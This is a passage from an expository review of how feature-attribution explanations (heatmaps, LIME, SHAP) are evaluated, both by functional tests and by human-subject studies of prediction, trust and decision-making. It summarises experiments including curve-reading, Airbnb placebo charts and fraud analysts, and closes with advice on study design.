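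| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy (chance = .500) | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons before collecting the data. For each, they tested whether accuracy fell and whether they could rule out a fall of .10 or more (two extra errors in 20 trials). They called a fall "meaningful" if they detected it and could not rule out that it was .10 or more.

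| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −.066 | −.148 to .017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −.146 | −.222 to −.070 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −.165 | −.240 to −.090 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −.081 | −.142 to −.019 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −.019 | −.070 to .032 | No meaningful difference |

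The data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of nearly three answers in 20, so the inconclusive result does not mean that a 15% error is harmless.

Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make no difference. A steady decline fits the means about as well. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the first two steps, and at 70% overlap it was only .044 above chance, so it had almost no room to fall further.

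The mean for the 100% group obscures two peaks in the scores, one at high accuracy and one near chance. Twenty-three of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of doing that, so fewer than one such score would be expected if all 51 had guessed. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above .75, and the standard deviation of the scores was barely above the .11 expected from guessing.

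Fully correct heatmaps were therefore not sufficient for understanding, even with a simple rule and immediate feedback. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw them named the right rule. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, since 11 of the 23 high scorers named a wrong rule or none. Others seem to have had trouble with the format. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and not the shape of the curve underneath.

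The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much the correct maps helped, or whether the badly shifted ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the bump.

### Separating false positives from false negatives

Shifting a heatmap creates both false negatives and false positives. At 70% overlap, the highlighted region covered 21 of the bump's 30 points, missed 9, and included 9 that contained only random walk. Participants may have failed because part of the bump was unmarked, or because they studied the wrong part of the curve. The results fit either explanation, so they can't show whether removing false positives alone would have helped.

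There is one hint that some false positives do little harm. To make the heatmaps look realistic, Baer and colleagues added noise to 30% of the time points, including in the 100% group. Based on their procedure, roughly 40% of the total score in a "fully correct" map lay outside the bump, spread thinly over the rest of the curve. Importance mass error would penalise such a map heavily, yet 23 people predicted the AI well with it. Presumably they could ignore faint, scattered scores but not a solid block in the wrong place.

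A follow-up experiment could vary the two errors independently:

| Group | Bump points marked | Bump points missed | Other points marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| False negatives only | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| False positives only | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Both | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| Random position | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| No heatmap | – | – | – |

Comparing the first four groups would show how much each error lowers scores and whether it lowers them more when the other error is present. The last two groups would show whether a flawed map is better or worse than none. The marked area also differs between groups, so the researchers should vary the length of the bump to separate the effect of area from that of error. If scores in each group had a standard deviation of about .20, detecting a difference of .08 between two groups with 80% power would take roughly 100 people per group, twice as many as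 Baer and colleagues had.

This design covers only false positives on points that the AI ignores. Suppressors need a different task because the AI does use them. Participants could see two curves, the second of which is a suppressor: it records some of the noise in the first, and the AI uses it to subtract that noise. Half the participants would get a map that marks both curves, and the other half would get a map that marks only the first.

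Leaving the suppressor blank could well make forward simulation harder. In the earlier two-feature example, a person who judged only by whether x₁ was positive would agree with the classifier about seven times in eight, while a person who combined x₁ with the suppressor correctly could agree every time. But if the researchers asked which curve is associated with the target, people shown the map without the suppressor should do better. Asking both questions in one experiment could show directly whether the value of removing such scores depends on what the reader wants to know.

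### When real attributions help people predict a model

Earlier studies used real models and real attribution methods, which makes them more lifelike and harder to interpret.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students predicted each network's outputs before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME. On the income data, LIME raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. On the film reviews, it raised their accuracy by 1 point, with an interval from about −9 to 11.

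Of the ten combinations of explanation and data, only the income one produced a statistically significant result. With ten comparisons, luck alone would produce a result at least that strong about 13% of the time. Everyone answered first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have contributed to any improvement. In the forward task, the students had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some said this was difficult.

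The network rated one of their film reviews positive, but the rating became negative when the researchers replaced three words, such as changing "bittersweet" to "teary". LIME had marked all three words but given each a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so a reader had no reason to expect from these weights that changing the words would reverse the rating. Across all types of explanation, only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were right.

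People's errors on the forward task could mean that the attribution lacks the necessary information or that people fail to extract it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the task with a software agent in place of the students. After 16 training examples with LIME, the agent predicted the model's output correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for people. This gap suggests that people missed information in the attributions, but two differences weaken that inference. The agent received an explanation for each input it was tested on, which may have given away the answer, whereas Hase and Bansal withheld those explanations in their forward test. The agent also started from a higher baseline, so LIME improved its accuracy by 12 points, about as much as it improved the students'.

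Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided the practice problem by giving each participant only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed 723 after screening. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice more with new images. The three scenarios were

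- a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background;
- a network that distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to non-experts;
- a network that often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

The table shows participants' accuracy with each type of map, divided by the accuracy of people who saw no map and averaged over the rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes. The control map marks eye-catching parts of the image without using the network.

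| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Attributions can teach people something true about a network. GradCAM's coarse maps worked best when the network relied on the snow, and plain gradients were among the best methods for leaves, where the clues are fine details such as veins. None of the maps helped people with the foxes.

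Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox maps failed because they show where to look but not what to look for. They support this with their finding that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. That fits the lesion example, but the evidence comes from only three scenarios, which also differ in the network, the images and how much participants already knew.

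### Whether better test scores mean better understanding

Colin and colleagues compared the usefulness of six attribution methods to people with the methods' deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. If functional tests such as deletion measured what readers need, the methods that score well would be expected to help people most. However, the methods' maps also differ in sharpness, colour and how much of the image they mark, so a faithful but noisy map could be less useful than a less faithful one simply because it is harder to read. The deletion score also depends on how the tester replaces pixels.

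Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three saliency methods using user ratings, human tasks and seven functional metrics, and each type of evaluation produced different results. They showed 166 technology graduates saliency maps for 12 classes of photograph. The participants estimated how often the network classified each class correctly, then predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

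| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions on single images | Metrics on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 of 7 |
| Guided Backprop | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 of 7 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 of 7 |

Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. GradCAM did best on the human tasks, although its lead over Guided Backprop on single images was not statistically significant. Guided Backprop did best on the metrics, but the seven metrics did not include randomisation tests, on which it had done badly in earlier work.

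The gaps between methods are small, and the study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped. Kares and colleagues also looked for links between metric scores and human accuracy within each method, and found several where better metric scores went with lower accuracy. These links are weak evidence, because the metric scores varied only across the 12 classes and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. A class that was hard to judge for some other reason could have produced such a link.

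In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people photographs with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. With everyday images, participants judged correctly 72.4% of the time without a heatmap and 72.6% with a GradCAM heatmap. Accuracy was 72.1% with a heatmap from a separate program that finds prominent objects without using the network, and 76.1% with three similar training photographs. With dog breeds, no type of heatmap improved accuracy over having none.

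Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps that overlapped more with the labelled object led to better decisions, and found correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. But a person who recognises a lorikeet can judge the label without the heatmap, so the task tests knowledge of birds as well as understanding of the network. The researchers acknowledge that they could not control what participants already knew. The network was also wrong on two thirds of the images, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, only five points below the 72%.

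These studies give good reason to doubt that a higher functional score means better understanding. They can't show that correctness is unimportant, because none of them changed correctness while keeping everything else the same. Baer and colleagues did, and found that large errors matter. They also list three recent experiments that compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones on tasks such as identifying birds. The wrong explanations made people do worse at the task with the AI's help, but the experiments didn't measure whether people could predict the AI.

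In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images and found that heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or even made it worse. The task mattered more than the choice of attribution method, which made surprisingly little difference. When people had to judge the AI, heatmaps usually helped only on inputs where the AI was wrong.

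### How often researchers test explanations on people

Human-subject studies of understanding are rare, although the best-known figure probably exaggerates how rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those (0.7% of all 18,254) had tested an explanation on people.

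Their search terms did not include "user study", the most common name for such research, so they must have missed many papers. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated explanations with users. The true share depends on which papers count as explainability research, but by any of these counts, most methods reach users without being tested on people.

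Many existing tests are weak. Pičulin and colleagues report that most lack a baseline, placebo explanations or enough detail for others to repeat them. Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 omitted the number of participants, and several relied on two or three experts. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers from five years of such research, so new studies have enough earlier work to learn from.

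### Why human studies are not enough

Functional tests would still be needed even with more human studies, because people are poor judges of whether an attribution is correct. The usual mistake, described in *AttributionLab* (2023), is to assume that a heatmap is correct because it highlights the object in a photograph, which is what a person would use to do the task. The network may be using something else, in which case the heatmap is wrong.

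Scoring attributions by their agreement with human annotations makes the same mistake. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) discusses this practice using a review that contains the phrase "used to be my favorite". A person reads the phrase as a complaint. A crude network might treat "favorite" as evidence of a positive review and still classify the review as negative because of other words. The correct attribution for that network would mark "favorite" as positive, and it would score lower for disagreeing with the human annotations.

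People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct attribution because it looks strange. Haufe and colleagues expect a radiologist to trust a cancer diagnosis if the heatmap marks the tissue that the radiologist also finds suspicious. If the network also uses healthy tissue as a suppressor, a heatmap that correctly shows this may persuade the radiologist that the network is faulty, while a less complete heatmap that omits the healthy tissue would be more convincing.

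Forward simulation is less vulnerable to these mistakes because it scores people on what they can predict, not what they like. However, Colin and colleagues point out that an attribution could encode the answer, for example with a bright dot on the left for "husky" and on the right for "wolf". If participants could see the map during the test, they would all predict perfectly without learning anything about the network.

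An incorrect attribution can still help people predict a model's output. Suppose an attribution marks the duplicate blood pressure column that the hospital's model ignores. Doctors who study it will learn that high readings in that column go with high risk, and they will predict the model's output for ordinary patients as well as doctors given the correct attribution. Only editing one column without the other would reveal the mistake, which a functional test can do quickly.

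## Usefulness, as judged and as measured

Being able to predict a model's output does not make a doctor better at treating patients. People call an explanation useful because users say it helped, because experts find it convincing, or because it improves decisions. Researchers often use ratings and expert approval as substitutes for evidence about decisions because they are much easier to collect.

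### What users say

After the curve-reading experiment, Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate five statements about the explanations. The ratings reflected how well people had predicted the AI only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. A hospital rarely knows whether its heatmaps are correct, so it cannot tell whether its doctors' ratings reflect how well they can predict the AI. The analysis of the ratings was exploratory, and nobody has psychometrically validated the questionnaire it draws on. Most people in the two groups with the worst heatmaps were also close to guessing, so there was little real skill for their ratings to reflect.

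Relying on ratings can also lead to choosing the wrong design. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. It explained its answer by showing four similar meals or listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's help.

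| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Judging meals: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judging meals: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging meals: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people judged the meals themselves, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. A designer could not have learned this from the prediction task, where accuracy was the same for both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting an AI forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore them. Forward simulation is therefore an imperfect substitute for real decisions too.

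Explanations seemed to help overall. People who saw them judged 74% of meals correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's recommendation. But the group without explanations had just 19 people, and the statistical test treated every answer as independent, which exaggerates its precision. Always following the AI would have been correct for about 75% of meals.

### What experts find plausible

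Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Researchers usually measure it by comparing a heatmap with the region a person marked as important. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review in which 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, making it the most common criterion. They examine six reasons for using it and reject them all.

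1. *Plausible explanations are easier to understand.* Jin and colleagues agree, but point out that an implausible explanation can be clear too. If a model answers "bee" because it sees a flower, a heatmap on the flower with a caption naming it is implausible and easy to understand.
2. *They make the model more transparent.* Plausibility compares an explanation with human knowledge, while faithfulness compares it with the model. Jin and colleagues argue that the two are independent once the explanation is fixed.
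3. *They make the AI more trustworthy.* A plausible explanation makes people readier to accept a particular answer, even a wrong one. Users who discover such mistakes may stop trusting the whole system.
4. *People judge one another's explanations this way.* A person's reasons are a poor answer key for a model that may have decided differently.
5. *They show that the model has learned sensible features.* That would be a merit of the model. If a developer keeps the model and switches to an attribution method with more plausible maps, the model's wrong predictions will look more convincing as well.
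6. *They indicate a correct prediction.* In two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions.

The fourth and fifth replies are the strongest. The second is weaker because a developer who compares attribution methods is comparing different explanations, and plausibility and faithfulness may well be correlated across them, especially if an accurate model relies on the same evidence as people do. XAI-TRIS also scores heatmaps against marked pixels, but its marks are a better test of correctness than a radiologist's would be because they come from how the researchers built the data.

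Jin and colleagues support the third reply with a theorem. Suppose plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, and people decide whether to accept its advice on plausibility alone. A person and an AI together can then never be more accurate than the better of the two. For example, let a doctor be right 75% of the time and the AI 80%. If convincing heatmaps lead the doctor to accept 90% of all advice, their joint accuracy is

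0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 75% = 79.5%.

Now suppose the heatmaps look odd when the AI is wrong, so the doctor accepts 95% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. If the doctor's own judgement is equally good in both kinds of case, joint accuracy rises to

80% × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.75) + 20% × 0.5 × 0.75 = 86.5%.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that only plausibility affects acceptance. Real doctors have their own opinions and may see how confident the AI is, so they could outperform the AI even with uninformative heatmaps.

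Jin and colleagues therefore keep plausibility as an intermediate measure and recommend checking how strongly it correlates with whatever the user needs to detect, such as a wrong diagnosis. In their earlier work on grading brain tumours, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision was around 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 attribution methods.

Plausibility is also a reasonable check on communication. Radiologists will learn little from even a faithful heatmap if they cannot connect the highlighted regions with anything they recognise. The developer could then add a caption or make the display clearer without changing the attribution scores.

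### Accepting right and wrong advice

Many experiments have reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87%. When an AI is more accurate than people, an explanation that merely persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy.

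Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, and roughly 100 completed each version of the experiment. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either LIME highlights in the review or highlights and short arguments written by a person.

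On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw LIME highlights for that answer scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

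The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, so participants may have learned to be wary. The estimates for wrong advice are also uncertain because the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the law questions.

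Better-liked explanations did not lead to better decisions. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the human-made explanations useful, compared with 38% for the AI's, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Some participants said that highlights helped them read faster, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

### Placebo explanations

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to look at explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and say which model would be more accurate. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. They gave some participants bar charts of random scores to test whether an extra chart changes decisions regardless of what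 it shows.

Each participant saw one type of chart for ten pairs of models. Ridge and lasso are linear models, and their charts showed the models' own weights. The "dense" data had 19 numeric features, and the "sparse" data added eight more, mostly categorical.

| Chart | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
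| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On the sparse data, people did 13.5 points better with random scores than with the true weights of a ridge model. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants who learned nothing from the chart picked the model with the lower error on the displayed example. That rule gives the right answer for six of the ten sparse pairs and five of the ten dense ones, which almost exactly matches the results for random scores. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

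The ridge weights were correct under the functional definition because they were the model. They may have misled people who read them as facts about prices, and Dinu and colleagues warn that such weights can falsely attribute importance. SHAP beat the placebo by 9 points on the sparse data, which is reasonable evidence that its scores helped. However, the results varied greatly with the listing shown, and there were only ten.

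### Fraud analysts at work

Most participants in these experiments were online workers whose only stake was a small bonus. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) studied three professional fraud analysts who review orders for a large online shop. Jesus and colleagues had tested the same analysts in 2021 and concluded that explanations improved their accuracy. But in that experiment half the orders were fraudulent, the analysts could only approve or reject, and every mistake counted equally.

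Amarasinghe and colleagues made the test more like the real job. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate doubtful orders to a senior colleague, and measured lost revenue. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the shop $300, mainly because it attracts more fraud and penalties, and that blocking a genuine one costs $80 in lost sales. The analysts judged 500 orders in each of seven conditions. Two were placebos, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

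| Information shown | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Possible revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79 | 77% | 49% | 9.5% |
| Details and model's risk score | 51 | 82% | 49% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67 | 82% | 38% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 66 | 81% | 41% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 58 | 83% | 39% | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | 56 | 83% | 39% | 9.0% |
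| Score and irrelevant details | 62 | 81% | 30% | 9.7% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. Compared with the score alone, none of the three real explanations significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, and two slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per order. Accuracy is a poor measure in this task because approving every order would be 85% accurate, better than any row in the table, while catching no fraud.

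The analysts nevertheless felt that the real explanations helped. The share of decisions they were "sure" about rose by more than 10 percentage points compared with the score alone. They noticed the difference in content, since they were less confident with the placebos, but their decisions were about as good with either.

The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which one reversed the earlier conclusion. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders. The analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, which gave them time to learn to ignore unhelpful explanations and may account for some of the differences in speed.

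### Language models as stand-in users

Professional analysts are scarce, and some researchers now use language models instead. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a model forecast a household's weekly electricity use from inputs such as the previous week's use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two older language models, turned the forecasts' SHAP scores into short texts. They then made 2,730 judgements about the forecasts, some with the texts and some without. They had the SHAP scores in nearly every comparison, so the experiment tests what the texts added to the scores.

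| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 42% | 39% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with its inputs | 53% | 58% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36% | 41% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95% | 98% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30% | 15% |

Only the drop in the last row was statistically significant. The texts for the corrupted data described the SHAP scores faithfully, which apparently made bad forecasts look normal.

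Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that the texts raised confidence regardless of content, but the evidence is mixed. In a placebo test, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with a text about a different week. The increase with the wrong text narrowly missed statistical significance. In the three tasks at the top of the table, adding a text did not significantly raise confidence. The fraud analysts, by contrast, were clearly more confident with real explanations than with placebos, so language models may not react to explanations as professionals do.

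*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a more positive result. Language models predicted another model's answers better when a simple template showed them the sentence with the highest attribution score. A more fluent rewrite of the same evidence produced only very small gains.

An experiment of this kind can show that an explanation contains usable information, because the stand-in could not improve without it. It is therefore a cheap way to screen explanations before recruiting people. A failure is harder to interpret, since the stand-in may have missed information that a person would notice. Neither result shows how much a tired analyst with a queue of orders will read, or how readily a doctor will defer to a machine. Lukassen and colleagues expect fluent text to sway people more easily than it swayed their models, but acknowledge that only human studies can confirm this. They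 also cite evidence that language models match human ratings on broad qualities but are less reliable at checking numbers, which the tasks in their study require.

### Useful but false, correct but useless

Suppose an attribution wrongly gives a high score to the hospital's random record number. A puzzled doctor opens the patient's file and discovers that someone mistyped the blood pressure, so the false explanation leads to a better decision. Now suppose the hospital scans every patient with a risk score above 0.25. The 70-year-old patient, who scores 0.30, will get a scan whatever the attribution shows, so even a perfect attribution cannot improve that decision.

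So neither usefulness nor correctness guarantees the other. The Airbnb experiment includes a case where participants chose well with random scores and one where they chose poorly with true weights. But a benefit due to luck is unlikely to last. When participants saw random scores with the dense data, their accuracy fell back to 50%.

A correct explanation helps most when the user needs to know something about the model that its predictions don't reveal. Bansal and colleagues describe a model of pneumonia deaths that treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying. Doctors who saw this in an explanation of the whole model suspected that the model had learned a spurious correlation. An explanation that left out the effect of asthma because it looked implausible would have been useless to them.

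### Designing a study

To find out whether attributions help, a hospital needs a comparison that isolates their effect. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment in which five anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations to predict dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. The anaesthetists did better than they had without the system, but nobody tested them with the model's predictions alone, so SHAP may have contributed nothing.

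Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report advice from a seminar on this problem at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The participants recommend checking an explanation's faithfulness by computation before showing it to anyone. They say studies should then measure what people think they understand separately from what they can demonstrate, and distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which researchers can observe in people's choices.

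In one of their examples, a nurse has one free intensive-care bed and ten patients. The nurse chooses a patient, sees an AI's ranking that is right 80% of the time, and then makes a final choice. One group of nurses sees only the ranking, a second also sees an attribution, and a third also sees a counterfactual explanation. The researchers count how often nurses follow right advice, reject right advice and follow wrong advice, and report the nurses' accuracy separately for right and wrong rankings.

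This design would have revealed the pattern on the beer reviews, where gains and losses nearly cancelled. But it has no placebo group, so it could not show whether an improvement came from the explanation's content. Asking for a first choice may also change the result. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people decided much more accurately when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. On a real ward, the nurse might see the ranking immediately, without making a first choice.

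The right measure also depends on the user. For auditors, the seminar's participants ask whether the auditor understands the system and whether the explanations are faithful and cover enough cases, rather than measuring reliance or joint accuracy. An auditor who correctly finds that a hiring model uses sex has learned something useful even if no hiring decision changes. But the seminar's plan for auditing a hiring model relies heavily on a questionnaire about how well the model seems to do its job, and a convincing false explanation could lead to very favorable answers.
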